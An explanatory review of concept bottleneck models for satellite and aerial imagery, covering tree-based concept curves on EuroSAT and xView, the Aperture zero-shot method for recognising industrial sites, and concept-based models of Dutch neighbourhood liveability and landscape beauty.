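For *a* = 0.2, *b* is 0.6 and the sum is 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. For *a* = 0.8, *b* is 0 and the sum is 3. Both sums are correct. Adding *b* raises the explained variance to 94%, so training gives it a positive weight. If *a* were the score for "lane markings" and *b* the score for "wildflowers", the explanation would count wildflowers as evidence for a highway. A model with one curve per concept explained 99% of the variance, and its curve for *b* was close to zero everywhere.

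### From boosted trees to one curve per concept

To find the curves, Bénard and colleagues first train boosted trees with XGBoost, a widely used program. For each class, XGBoost builds 100 small decision trees. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the sum of their outputs is the logit. Trees suit these concept scores well because they work with thresholds, but nobody can read a hundred of them at once.

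The next step splits this sum into parts that a person can plot. For concept scores s_1, s_2 and so on, the logit becomes

f(s) = f_0 + Σ_j f_j(s_j) + Σ_{j<k} f_jk(s_j, s_k) + …

Here f_0 is a constant, f_j is the curve for concept *j*, and f_jk is the joint effect of concepts *j* and *k*. The same logit can be split in many ways. If the logit is s_1 + s_2, for instance, the joint term could contain the whole sum and both curves could be flat, which would make the curves useless as an explanation.

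The Hoeffding decomposition requires each term of the logit to average to zero over images that share the same scores for only some of that term's concepts. A joint term can then contain only what the simpler terms cannot express, and under mild conditions there is exactly one way to split the logit.

Computing this split is difficult when concepts tend to occur together. The method in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) handles one tree at a time. The tree's thresholds divide the range of each concept score into intervals, and each curve has one height per interval. The algorithm fits these heights to reproduce the tree's output as closely as possible while keeping to the averaging rule. It then adds up the curves from all the trees.

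Suppose a tree outputs 2 if the score for lane markings is above 0.4 and the score for vegetation is below 0.6, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations of high and low scores are equally common, the constant is 0.5. The curve for lane markings is −0.5 below its threshold and +0.5 above it, and the curve for vegetation is +0.5 below its threshold and −0.5 above it. For an image with lane markings and little vegetation, the constant and the two curves add up to 1.5, and the joint term adds the remaining 0.5 to reach the tree's output of 2.

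Bénard and colleagues use only the constant and the single-concept curves. With at most ten concepts per class, joint terms were never important enough to include.

### Selecting the concepts

A concept matters to a class if its curve takes very different values for different images. The method therefore divides each curve's variance by the variance of the whole logit and keeps the concepts with the largest ratios. The cut-off depends on the chosen number of effective concepts per class.

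Most concepts should count consistently for or against a class. To find the direction, the method adds up all the rises along a curve and divides the total by the combined size of the rises and falls. If the result is above 0.8, the curve may only rise, and if it is below 0.2, the curve may only fall. XGBoost then trains again with just the selected concepts and these restrictions. The method then shifts each curve to start at 0 for a score of 0, so that a rising curve can only add to the logit and a falling one can only subtract from it.

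Bénard and colleagues prove that, in the exact decomposition, a concept that adds no information about the class beyond the relevant concepts gets a curve of zero. The proof requires that no concept score can be calculated from the others. The CLIP embeddings used here have 768 numbers, so any list of more than 768 concepts breaks this condition. The list for RESISC45 has 2,250, so the proof doesn't cover it, and only experiments can show whether the method works there.

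### A sufficient set of concepts for one prediction

Even a short list of concepts may include some that made no difference to a particular prediction. Bénard and colleagues look for a sufficient set, a group of concepts whose scores guarantee the prediction whatever the other scores are. Every concept in the set must be necessary for this guarantee. Logicians call such a set a prime implicant.

The invented highway model from earlier predicts a highway if a weighted sum is positive. The sum is 3 times the score for lane markings, plus 2 times the score for on-ramps, minus 4 times the score for vegetation, minus 1. The scores here are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. If we keep the scores for lane markings and vegetation and set on-ramps to its worst value, 0, the sum is 2.7 − 0.8 − 1 = 0.9. This is still positive, so the on-ramp score is unnecessary for the prediction. If we keep only the lane markings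 score, vegetation could also take its worst value, 1, and the sum would fall to −2.3. Lane markings and a low vegetation score are therefore a sufficient set, and neither is enough alone.

With several classes, the predicted class has to beat every rival. For each rival, let d_j be the predicted class's curve for concept *j* minus the rival's curve, and let d_0 be the difference between their constants. A set *S* is sufficient if, for every rival,

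d_0 + Σ_{j in S} d_j(s_j) + Σ_{j not in S} min d_j > 0,

where min d_j is the lowest value that the difference can take for any score from 0 to 1. The algorithm starts with the strongest rival and adds concepts in order of how far their actual values exceed their worst values. It stops when the predicted class is certain to win, then continues with the next rival. At the end, it tries to remove each concept in turn. The result contains nothing superfluous, although a different sufficient set might be smaller.

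On EuroSAT with five concepts per class, the sufficient set contained 2.3 of the five on average. The average was the same for a weighted sum, so this kind of explanation doesn't depend on the curves. The explanation also has to rule out every other class, so at 2.3 concepts for each of EuroSAT's ten classes, it involves about 23 contributions.

### Accuracy and redundant concepts

EuroSAT has 27,000 satellite images in 10 classes of land cover and land use, and RESISC45 has 31,500 images in 45 classes. The researchers compared their curves with a weighted sum, using the same CLIP scores and initial concepts for both. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

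In a separate test, they added a degraded copy of every concept to the list. They made each copy by capping the highest 20% of the concept's scores and adding random noise, so the copy held no new information about the image. The last two columns show the share of each method's selected concepts that were copies.

| Images | Concepts per class | Accuracy, weighted sum | Accuracy, curves | Copies, weighted sum | Copies, curves |
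|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 3 | 0.742 | 0.812 | – | – |
| EuroSAT | 5 | 0.830 | 0.864 | 50% | 0% |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 53% | 0.7% |
| RESISC45 | 3 | 0.673 | 0.816 | – | – |
| RESISC45 | 5 | 0.835 | 0.845 | 42% | 3.5% |
| RESISC45 | 10 | 0.883 | 0.875 | 48% | 11% |

The curves help most when the model is limited to very few concepts. With ten per class, their advantage nearly disappears on EuroSAT, and the weighted sum is slightly better on RESISC45. When SigLIP replaces CLIP, the weighted sum is also more accurate on EuroSAT at three concepts per class, with an accuracy of 0.756 compared with 0.678 for the curves.

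The difference in selected copies is much larger. Half of the concepts on the extended list were copies, so the weighted sum selected them about as often as random selection would have. EBM, another program that fits one curve per concept, was tested too. Only 1.2% of the concepts it selected on EuroSAT were copies, at five concepts per class, so much of the improvement there may come from using curves rather than from the Hoeffding decomposition. On RESISC45, 64% of the concepts EBM selected were copies, but the researchers shortened its training because the full version would have taken too long.

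The test covers a fairly easy kind of redundancy, since the original concept is always available and always better than its copy. When the researchers made the copies by squaring the original scores and adding noise, copies made up 20% of the concepts their method chose on RESISC45 with five concepts per class, compared with 78% of those the weighted sum chose.

### A highway and a lake

One EuroSAT image that Bénard and colleagues explain in detail shows a highway. The model may use ten concepts per class on average, and seven contribute to the highway logit. Four of the seven belong to the sufficient set. Three of those count for a highway: one for ramps, one for bridges and intersections, and "markings and lanes for traffic". The fourth, a concept for docks and marinas, counts against it. The model probably uses this concept to rule out a river, which also looks like a long strip from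 above. In a version with five concepts per class, docks raise the logit for "River" and lower the one for "Highway".

The concept "natural and organic growth patterns" contributes −4.70, because the road runs through green surroundings. In other images its contribution falls to around −9. The concept still isn't in the sufficient set, because the model would predict a highway here even if the concept's contribution had its lowest possible value.

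The image cannot show lane markings, even though an explanation based on them sounds sensible. EuroSAT's Sentinel-2 satellite images have a ground sampling distance of 10 metres, so a single pixel is wider than two traffic lanes. The score for "markings and lanes for traffic" must depend on something else typical of highways, perhaps a long grey strip. Bénard and colleagues consider such concepts visible from above, but they are visible only in images with much higher resolution.

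The weighted sum produced stranger explanations. With five concepts per class, "streetlights and road signs" and "regularly maintained and paved surfaces" both raised its logit for "Sea & Lake", while "surrounding urban or rural landscapes" was among the concepts that lowered it. Perhaps the positive and negative weights partly cancelled out, as in the simulation, and the combination separated water from land better than any one concept could.

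The curves avoided these two concepts but still included some other odd ones. "Often found in grasslands and meadows" raised the logit for "Sea & Lake", and "recreational activities (swimming, boating)" raised the logit for "Forest". The researchers suspect that CLIP associates forests with water because of their blue-green colour. Choosing better curves can't correct a concept score that measures something other than the concept. Bénard and colleagues state that their method reduces leakage between concepts, but that leakage about the target can still occur.

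They also tested how much the models depend on irrelevant concepts, using the ordinary photographs of CIFAR-10. They picked out concepts that clearly didn't belong to the class they supported, such as "horse's foot" for frogs, and set their contributions to zero. Accuracy fell from 0.964 to 0.851 for the weighted sum, but only from 0.962 to 0.951 for the curves. The comparison favours the curves somewhat, because they lost 5 concepts and the weighted sum lost 13. But the weighted sum had learned to use those 13 concepts, and they contributed a good deal to its accuracy.

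### Explaining an object detector

Many users of overhead images want to find objects rather than classify whole scenes. An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. Bénard and colleagues tried to explain a detector on the xView dataset, combining some of its 60 classes into three groups: vehicles, aircraft and maritime vessels. The dataset, which Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) introduced in *xView*, contains over a million labelled objects in satellite images with a ground sampling distance of 0.3 metres.

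Ordinary concepts such as "wheels" or "windows" help little with such small objects, so the researchers wrote 73 new ones with a language model's help. Of these, 48 mainly describe the object's shape and colour, as in "white cross-shaped object" or "dark hull with a foamy trail". The other 25 describe the surroundings, as in "a satellite image of a runway". CLIP scores the object concepts on a tight crop around the detector's box and the background concepts on a crop ten times as wide and as high.

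The concept model learns to reproduce the detector's logits for each box rather than to predict the true class. The table shows how often its predicted class matched the detector's, again with equal weight for each class.

| Concepts per class | Weighted sum | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The gap at five concepts was much smaller when both methods learned the true classes of labelled objects. The weighted sum reached an accuracy of 0.906 and the curves reached 0.942. Bénard and colleagues attribute the larger gap with the detector to its logits, which vary continuously and so need a more flexible model than yes-or-no labels do.

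In their example, the detector finds a car that covers only a few pixels. Two concepts, the road around the car and "white blurry shape on darker background", strongly raise the logit for "vehicle". Four others, associated with aircraft or vessels, lower it. This is a believable account of how a person might identify the car.

The concept model's explanation may not be how the detector identified the object. The concept model gets its scores from CLIP, without using the detector's internal numbers, and only learns to give similar answers. The detector could recognise an aircraft by its wings while the concept model relies on the runway, and the two would still agree on nearly every aircraft at an airport. Even with five concepts per class, the curves explained only 65% to 76% of the variance in the detector's logits. Pasting the same aircraft onto water and running the detector again could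 test whether the detector uses the surroundings.

The method also explains only what kind of object is in a box, not why the detector put the box there. Most of the detector's errors were missed objects, and it missed about a fifth of the vehicles and vessels. The concept model cannot explain these misses because a missed object has no box.

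## How can a model use details that fill only a few pixels?

EuroSAT's satellite images don't record details as small as lane markings. Sharper images often do, but these details are lost when a model shrinks the image to a standard size. In September 2026, Mondal and colleagues released Aperture, a concept bottleneck model for this problem. It recognises industrial sites in images of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, which cover about 4 km² at a ground sampling distance of roughly 0.5 metres.

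A chimney helps to identify a coal power plant, but a crop containing the chimney and its immediate surroundings covers less than 0.4% of an image of the plant. Aperture shrinks every view to 224 by 224 pixels, so each pixel in a view of the whole site covers about 9 metres. A chimney 15 to 30 metres wide at its base is then two or three pixels wide.

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, measured how much the size of a detail affects the accuracy of multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. They asked several models from 2024 and earlier about text in photographs. LLaVA-1.5 answered 39% of the questions correctly when the text filled less than 0.5% of the photograph, compared with 51% when it filled at least 5%. Adding an enlarged crop of the text raised its accuracy on small text from 39% to 70%. For GPT-4o, a stronger model,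 the crop raised accuracy on small text from 66% to 76%. In the models whose internal numbers they could inspect, the right part of the photograph had a strong influence even when the answer was wrong, so the models had apparently located the text but couldn't make it out.

### Scores from "yes" and "no"

Aperture needs no training on images of industrial sites. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model writes a description of each concept, and people review which concepts belong to which type of site. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model that anyone can download, then checks whether the described part is visible.

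Each description covers what the part looks like, what it might be confused with, and usually where it is. Chimneys at Indian coal plants, for example, are described as one to six concrete-grey dots with needle-thin shadows 150 to 300 metres long. The description also covers how cooling towers and transmission towers differ from chimneys.

A "yes" or "no" answer doesn't distinguish a faint hint of a chimney from a clear view of one, and it often leaves two types of site with equal scores. Mondal and colleagues found that also asking the model for its confidence added almost nothing. Gemma 4 output a confidence of at least 0.9 in 98.7% of 35,200 answers, and the average was 0.934 for concepts it marked present and 0.933 for those it marked absent.

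Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found the same problem in a much smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, using 100 photographs of food with four possible answers each. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 however much Ferdous blurred, compressed or darkened the photographs. It was still 0.87 when the photographs were so dark that the model answered only 22% of the questions correctly.

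Aperture instead uses the numbers from which the model produces its answer. A language model computes a logit for every word that could come next. If z₁ is the logit for "yes" and z₀ the logit for "no", the concept score is

e^(z₁/τ) / (e^(z₁/τ) + e^(z₀/τ)).

Equal logits give a score of 0.5. The constant τ, set to 30, keeps scores from crowding together near 0 and 1, so strong and very strong evidence still get different scores.

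Similar probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well in most of Ferdous's tests. But they failed on the darkest photographs, so they are not a reliable warning when an image is very poor.

Other work used such probabilities before Aperture. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) uses the probability of "yes" to measure how well a text fits an image. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), by Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, presents a concept bottleneck for hate speech that scores adjectives with a language model's probabilities. Mondal and colleagues describe themselves as the first to use such probabilities in concept bottlenecks, but the hate speech bottleneck came earlier. It works on text and has a trained final predictor, so Aperture may still be the first bottleneck of this kind for images that needs no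 training.

### Zooming in on one quarter at a time

Because the ground sampling distance is known, a crop's width in pixels corresponds to a distance on the ground. Aperture uses this to give each concept a home scale, the crop width at which the model should check for it. The available widths are 4,096, 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 256 pixels, or about 2 km, 1 km, 500 m, 260 m and 130 m. The language model that writes the descriptions also picks each concept's home scale.

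The home scale for chimneys at Indian coal plants is 512 pixels. After Aperture shrinks a crop of that size to 224 pixels, each pixel covers about 1.2 metres, and the base of the chimney spans roughly 13 to 26 pixels instead of two or three.

Aperture divides the image into four quadrants and asks the model which one most likely contains the concept. It divides that quadrant in the same way and continues until it reaches the home scale, where it asks whether the concept is visible. This takes at most five questions per concept, while checking every crop at every width would take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341.

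The close-up lacks the layout of the site, so Aperture combines its score, s_H, with the score from the whole image, s_G:

c = (1 − α) · s_G + α · s_H, with α = 0.25.

If a chimney scores 0.3 in the whole image and 0.9 in the close-up, the combined score is 0.75 · 0.3 + 0.25 · 0.9 = 0.45. The final predictor averages the combined scores of each site type's own concepts and picks the type with the highest average. With 113 descriptions for six types, or about 19 per type, the close-up raises the average for "power plant" by only about 0.008.

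The search also has to choose the first quadrant from the view in which the chimney is hardest to see. It can use larger clues, such as the boiler building beside the chimney, but it can't go back after a wrong choice. *ZoomEye* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier search through image quadrants that can go back. It keeps a ranked list of unexplored regions and returns to them if it can't answer the question from the current one. With this search, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a set of high-resolution photographs rose from 49% to 83%.

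Evidence about a large site may lie in several distant parts of an overhead image. *GeoVista* (2026) reports that zooming in on one region, or on a sequence of ever smaller ones, is not enough in such cases. Aperture partly avoids this problem by running a separate search for each concept.

### Recognising facilities in three countries

Mondal and colleagues collected their own dataset, SiFC (Satellite Imagery Facility Concepts), because collections such as EuroSAT hardly test whether a model recognises parts. SiFC covers 800 sites, with 210 in India, 295 in the United States and 295 in China. They comprise 180 power plants, 180 iron and steel plants, 159 oil refineries, 158 sewage treatment plants, 74 nuclear plants and 49 terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG). Several types share parts such as storage tanks and cooling towers, so a model has to consider which parts appear together.

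The table gives macro-F1 in per cent. This is the average of the F1 scores for the six types, so rare types count as much as common ones. Of these methods, only VLG-CBM trains on labelled sites.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| CLIP, names of the site types only | 62.16 |
| LaZSL, concepts | 69.76 |
| VLG-CBM, trained on the other two countries | 68.21 |
| Gemma 4, names of the site types only | 70.40 |
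| Gemma 4, 44 concepts shared by all types | 70.78 |
| Gemma 4, descriptions for each type and country, whole image | 78.62 |
| The same descriptions, close-ups only | 55.09 |
| Aperture, whole image and close-ups | 80.19 |

*Interpretable Zero-Shot Learning with Locally-Aligned Vision-Language Model* (2025) describes LaZSL, which matches regions of an image with phrases for the attributes of each class. Aperture beat LaZSL, the best earlier method that needs no training, by more than 10 points. It also beat VLG-CBM, the best previously published bottleneck with a trained final predictor, by 12 points on sites in a country absent from VLG-CBM's training data.

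Aperture's advantage was smaller on 400 images from an older collection, with five types of site in the United States, France and Russia. It reached 76.55%, compared with 71.62% for VLG-CBM and 69.90% for LaZSL.

The comparison with VLG-CBM is about transfer between countries, so it doesn't show that training is useless. Mondal and colleagues also trained weighted sums on Gemma 4's concept scores, using sites either from the other two countries or from the same country as the test sites:

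| Concepts | Trained on the other countries | Trained on the same country |
|---|---|---|
| 44 shared concepts | 64.82 | 83.98 |
| Descriptions for each type and country | 68.15 | 84.53 |

A bottleneck trained on labelled sites from the same country beats Aperture by about four points. With this training, the 44 shared concepts do almost as well as the specific descriptions, so their scores must contain most of the information needed to tell the sites apart, and a plain average makes poor use of it.

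The weights transfer badly, and the researchers suggest that trained bottlenecks fit too closely to the countries they were trained on. Differences in the mix of sites may also contribute, because a trained predictor learns how common each type is, and steel plants make up 35% of the Chinese sites but 9% of the American ones.

Stated confidence worked better here, although it was a poor score for Aperture. When the researchers trained a weighted sum on it using the specific descriptions, macro-F1 in the unseen country was 74.36%, compared with 68.15% for probabilities. Stated confidence is little more than a yes or no, so it gives the weights less fine detail to adapt to. However, probabilities did better on the older collection.

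### Where the improvement comes from

Gemma 4 reached 70.40% using only the names of the site types, slightly more than LaZSL. Much of Aperture's lead over earlier methods may therefore come from replacing CLIP, which dates from 2021, with a model from 2026. The 44 shared concepts added only 0.4 points to the result from names. Replacing them with descriptions for each type and country added almost 8 points, by far the largest gain. Close-ups added another 1.6 points.

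That last gain amounts to roughly a dozen more correct answers among 800 sites. It may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the labels of those same sites to choose the settings for combining the two views. Close-ups alone did much worse than the whole image, and the search barely helped them. Crops with a fixed width of 2,048 pixels reached 54.9%, and crops at each concept's home scale reached 55.1%.

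A wider search that followed the three most promising paths raised the result for close-ups alone to 64.1%. The combined result stayed at about 80%, so better close-ups don't necessarily improve the final prediction. Mondal and colleagues call the dependence on the whole image a limitation, since evidence from the parts should ideally be enough.

The experiment also used smaller images than Gemma 4 can accept, which made small details harder to see. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a limit of 1,120 image units, each covering 48 by 48 pixels. That is enough for a square image about 1,600 pixels wide, with about 50 times as many pixels as Aperture's views. At that size, one pixel would cover about 1.3 metres of a whole site, which is nearly as detailed as the chimney's close-up. The researchers used 224 pixels to match CLIP, which makes the comparison with older methods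 fairer. But the experiment doesn't show whether a search is still useful when the model receives the whole image at the highest resolution it accepts.

Other multimodal models also did better with Aperture than with the names of the site types alone. Macro-F1 rose from 50.1% to 66.6% with GLM-4.6V, from 48.3% to 66.6% with Qwen3.5 and from 90.1% to 95.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini given only the six names identifies the type of site better than Aperture with Gemma 4 does, so Aperture with Gemma 4 makes sense only for someone who wants an explanation or a model they can download.

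### Concepts, or the class in other words?

Most of the gain comes from descriptions written for each type of site, but these may merely paraphrase the type rather than describe its parts. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), an earlier paper on CLIP, gives reason for doubt because it reports that random words worked about as well as a language model's descriptions, as long as the prompt still contained the class name.

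*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions without class names. On ImageNet, CLIP's accuracy was 55.3% with class names alone, 59.5% with names and descriptions, and 15.5% with descriptions alone. Choosing five descriptions per class from the same pool by how well they fitted images raised the accuracy with descriptions alone to 19.4%. Using a much larger pool, with no limit on the number per class, raised it to 45.5%. Descriptions can therefore carry information of their own, but those written from the class name carried little.

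Accuracy alone may not distinguish meaningful descriptions from random ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) deleted the class names from several sets of descriptions and tested whether images with similar description scores were also similar according to a separate image network. Random descriptions did much worse on this test than meaningful ones, although the two had given comparable accuracy with the names included.

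Mondal and colleagues want to keep the names of site types out of their questions, and the close-up questions about individual parts omit them. But the question about the whole image, as printed in their appendix, asks for a concept "of the kind found at" a site of the named type, and the question used to choose a quadrant also includes the name. Gemma 4 could therefore recognise a coal plant as a whole and then answer "yes" to most questions about the parts of coal plants. The whole-image score makes up three quarters of each combined score.

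This can't be the full explanation, because the names alone gave 70.40% and the descriptions 78.62%. The descriptions add information about what each type looks like, and a person can check much of it in the image. But each description combines several properties in a single question. In the researchers' example, a coal plant has a cooling tower beside boiler buildings and coal stockpiles, and a nuclear plant has a cooling tower beside a domed building. If the two scores differ, the reason may be the coal or the dome, although the explanation lists both scores under "cooling tower".

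The 44 shared concepts avoid this problem because every type of site uses the same description of a part. They were hardly better than the names without training, but came within a point of the specific descriptions when trained on labelled sites from the same country. This makes them the better choice where such labels exist.

Repeating the main experiment without the names would show how much Aperture depends on them. Labeling the visible parts of individual sites would also help, because SiFC lists concepts only for each type and so can't be used to measure concept accuracy.

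### Erasing parts of the image

Mondal and colleagues tested whether the scores respond to visible parts by editing 90 images, 15 for each type of site. They erased three typical parts one after another and filled each gap with matching background. In the images of coal plants, they erased the chimney first, then the cooling towers and finally the coal stockpile. The table shows how far the score for the correct type fell from its value for the intact image.

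| Method | One part erased | Two parts | Three parts | Steel plants, three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Concepts, whole image | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Concepts, close-ups | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Aperture | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

Erasing one part lowered Aperture's score hardly more than it lowered the score from names alone. For coal plants, erasing the chimney lowered Aperture's score by 0.05 and the score from names alone by 0.07. An average over many concepts can't change much when one part disappears, so a small drop doesn't mean that the model failed to detect the loss. The close-ups responded most strongly to the first two erasures, which suggests that they depend on the parts, even though they are worse at identifying the site.

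Erasing three parts lowered the scores a lot with every method, including the one without concepts. The experiment therefore shows that the predictions depend on the erased parts, but it is weak evidence that the concept scores measure those parts. The drops are also hard to compare, because one method's score is the probability of a site type, while the other methods' scores are averages over concepts.

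For steel plants, Aperture's score hardly changed after all three erasures, so its prediction must depend mainly on something else in the image, perhaps other parts or the general look of the site. A more direct test would record whether erasing the chimney lowers the "chimney" score without changing the "coal stockpile" score. Erasing an unimportant patch of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from the editing itself.

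### Updating a description

Because Aperture's concepts are written descriptions, a person can change them without retraining the model. A new description affects every later image, while intervening on a score corrects one concept in one image.

To reduce pollution, many brick kiln owners are converting fixed-chimney kilns to a cleaner design called zigzag. Mondal and colleagues took 100 converted sites and added visual signs of zigzag kilns to the original descriptions. The average score for a conversion rose from 0.343 to 0.727.

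The change in wording had a large effect, and it took far less work than collecting and labelling new images. But all 100 kilns had been converted, so the result doesn't show whether the new descriptions distinguish converted kilns from unconverted ones. A description that raised the score of every kiln, converted or not, would have produced the same increase. Anyone who wants to monitor conversions this way would first have to run both sets of descriptions on unconverted kilns and count the false alarms.

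## Can concepts explain estimates of liveability or biomass from above?

A person can check whether a power plant has a chimney if the image is sharp enough, but cannot see from an aerial photograph how content the residents are or how many tonnes of wood stand on a hectare of woodland. A model can still estimate such quantities because they tend to vary with visible features, such as greenery, building style or the texture of a tree canopy. The concepts then have to link these features to the quantity being estimated, and may be hard to see themselves.

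### Five parts of a liveability index

*Predicting the liveability of Dutch cities with aerial images* (Levering, Marcos and colleagues, 2023) uses a concept bottleneck model to estimate the liveability of Dutch neighbourhoods. The labels come from the Leefbaarometer, a Dutch government index that combines two linear regressions, which draw on more than 100 variables. One predicts how satisfied residents are, based on three survey questions. The other predicts house prices, on the assumption that people pay more to live in pleasant places. The liveability score is the average of the two results on a common scale.

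The variables fall into five domains:

- Population covers income, age, family composition and ethnic composition.
- Physical environment covers greenery, water, and nuisances such as railways.
- Safety covers recorded crimes.
- Amenities covers places such as cafes, schools and hospitals up to 20 km away.
- Buildings covers their age, type and ownership.

The index is a weighted sum, so each of its five domains contributes a separate part of the total. These parts, called domain scores, are the concepts. They add up to the liveability score, so the concept set is complete by construction, an advantage few bottleneck models have.

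The index scores squares of 100 by 100 metres, but many of its variables count everything within 200 metres. The researchers therefore cut out a photograph covering 500 by 500 metres around each square, at 1 metre per pixel. A standard image network turns the photograph into a list of numbers. A separate small network computes each domain score from this list, and a weighted sum of the five scores gives the liveability estimate. The model is trained on the domain scores and liveability together. Errors in the domain scores count 100 times as much as errors in liveability, so distorting a domain score to improve the final estimate would rarely reduce the total error.

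The data cover 51,781 squares in 13 towns and cities, four of which the researchers kept for testing. A thesis that includes the study, *Landscape quality assessments using deep learning* (Levering, 2024), compares the bottleneck with the same image network trained directly on liveability. In the four test places, the bottleneck explained 67.0% of the variance in liveability (R²) and the direct model 67.4%. The bottleneck was slightly better at ranking neighbourhoods. Ignoring ties, it ordered about 76% of pairs correctly, compared with 74% for the direct model (Kendall's τ of 0.521 and 0.484).

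### Towns absent from training

The next table gives the R² of the bottleneck model in each test place.

| Place | Population | Environment | Safety | Amenities | Buildings | Liveability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Dordrecht | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Hengelo | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Beesel | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

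The model still worked fairly well in Eindhoven and Hengelo, although they grew mainly through industry, unlike the older cities used for training. It did worst in Beesel, a municipality of about 13,000 people. The low R² for liveability there is partly misleading, because R² compares a model's errors with how much neighbourhoods differ in liveability, and neighbourhoods in a small municipality probably differ less. The typical error in liveability was smaller in Beesel (0.10) than in the three cities (0.14 to 0.17).

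The model really does fail on amenities in Beesel, where its error on that domain was larger than anywhere else. Most of the amenities that count lie outside the photograph. The model's predictions can rely on a hospital being fairly close in a city, but not around a village.

Levering and colleagues conclude that domains visible from above, which they take to be buildings and physical environment, transfer to new places better than the other three. The results only partly support this. R² was lower in the test places than on held-out squares from the training cities, by 16% for buildings, 27% for both population and safety, 30% for physical environment and 42% for amenities. Physical environment therefore transferred slightly worse by R² than population and safety, which are not visible from above, although it held up best on Kendall's τ. The safest conclusion is that buildings transferred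 well and amenities badly.

### What the domain scores explain

A concept bottleneck model for liveability might report that a low safety score pulled down the estimate for a neighbourhood. This is useful if the score is right, but it doesn't show what in the photograph led to the score. Crime isn't visible from the air, so the model has to infer safety from other features, perhaps blocks of flats that resemble those in high-crime parts of the training cities. A safe neighbourhood with similar flats would then get a low score too. A radiologist can check a "bone spur" score by looking at the x-ray, but checking the safety score requires crime records.

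The researchers plotted the numbers from which the model computes its buildings score, placing neighbourhoods with similar numbers close together. Dense historical centres, mainly in Amsterdam and Rotterdam, formed one distinct group, and districts built or renovated since 1990 formed another. This suggests that the score depends on visible building styles, but the plot doesn't show which features matter.

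The population score is also problematic because it includes ethnic composition. Critics objected that using such data without accounting for other differences between neighbourhoods can support false stereotypes. The makers of the index later corrected for income, but the criticism continued. Version 3.0 replaces the population domain with a broader one for social cohesion, but it came too late for this study. Levering therefore reports how accurately the model predicts the population score but does not interpret the patterns behind it. A neutral name like "population" can hide a contested choice of variables, and a bottleneck trained on the index reproduces that choice.

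*Applying foundation model embeddings towards urban livability evaluation* (2026) uses version 3.0 of the index and combines satellite images with surface heights, images of lights at night and the locations of places such as shops. Surface heights can show how tall buildings are, and night lights can help estimate population density and burglary. The paper acknowledges that no fixed set of sources can capture everything that affects liveability.

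Applying the models to other years or countries is also difficult. *Time Series Analysis of Urban Liveability* (2023) reports promising results for general trends when existing models are applied to new years, but concludes that methods are needed to handle differences between sets of images. Levering expects the Dutch model to do worse in Belgium or Germany, because what makes a place liveable depends on culture and policy.

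### When housing factors made the estimate worse

An earlier study had a very different result. In *Liveability from Above*, Levering, Marcos and Tuia (2021) predicted the quality of buildings from aerial photographs. The results became substantially worse when they added the intermediate task of predicting a list of housing factors to make the model interpretable.

They suggest that the unconstrained model relied on visual cues unrelated to the housing factors. If so, the list of factors did not fully describe what the network used, and predicting through the list discarded useful information. They also note that housing factors are hard to predict from above because façades are not visible.

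The five domain scores avoid the first of these difficulties because they add up to the target, but they are also broad. A network can estimate a single buildings score from any mixture of roofs, gardens and street layout, whereas with a list of housing factors it has to get each one right. The 2023 study predicted buildings better than any other concept, yet trying to break building quality down further had reduced accuracy two years earlier. The separate factors would have explained more, but aerial photographs apparently didn't contain enough evidence to estimate them.

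In *Cross-Modal Learning of Housing Quality in Amsterdam*, Levering, Marcos and colleagues predicted building quality about 30% better from Google Street View images than from aerial images alone. Adding Flickr photographs to the aerial images halved that gap. The experiment fits the point about façades, but it doesn't prove that façades made the difference, because street-level images differ from aerial ones in many other ways.

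### Landscape beauty and land cover

To predict landscape beauty, Levering and colleagues used five types of land cover that are visible from above as concepts: urban, agriculture, forests and natural areas, wetlands, and water. Their labels come from ScenicOrNot, a website where volunteers rated more than 200,000 ground-level photographs of Great Britain from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the ratings within squares of 1.6 by 1.6 km and trained a model to predict the average from a satellite image with a ground sampling distance of 10 metres.

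An ordinary weighted sum gives each type a single weight, so a forest would have the same effect beside a motorway as in the Scottish Highlands. The model therefore has several versions of each type, called modes, with a separate weight for each. For land-cover type *c* and mode *m*, the network computes a number z_cm and turns it into an activity,

r_cm = sigmoid(z_cm) · softmax(z_cm),

where the softmax compares the modes of the same type and makes one of them dominate. The concept score for a type is the sum of its modes' activities, and the predicted beauty is

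*b* + Σ_c Σ_m w_cm · r_cm.

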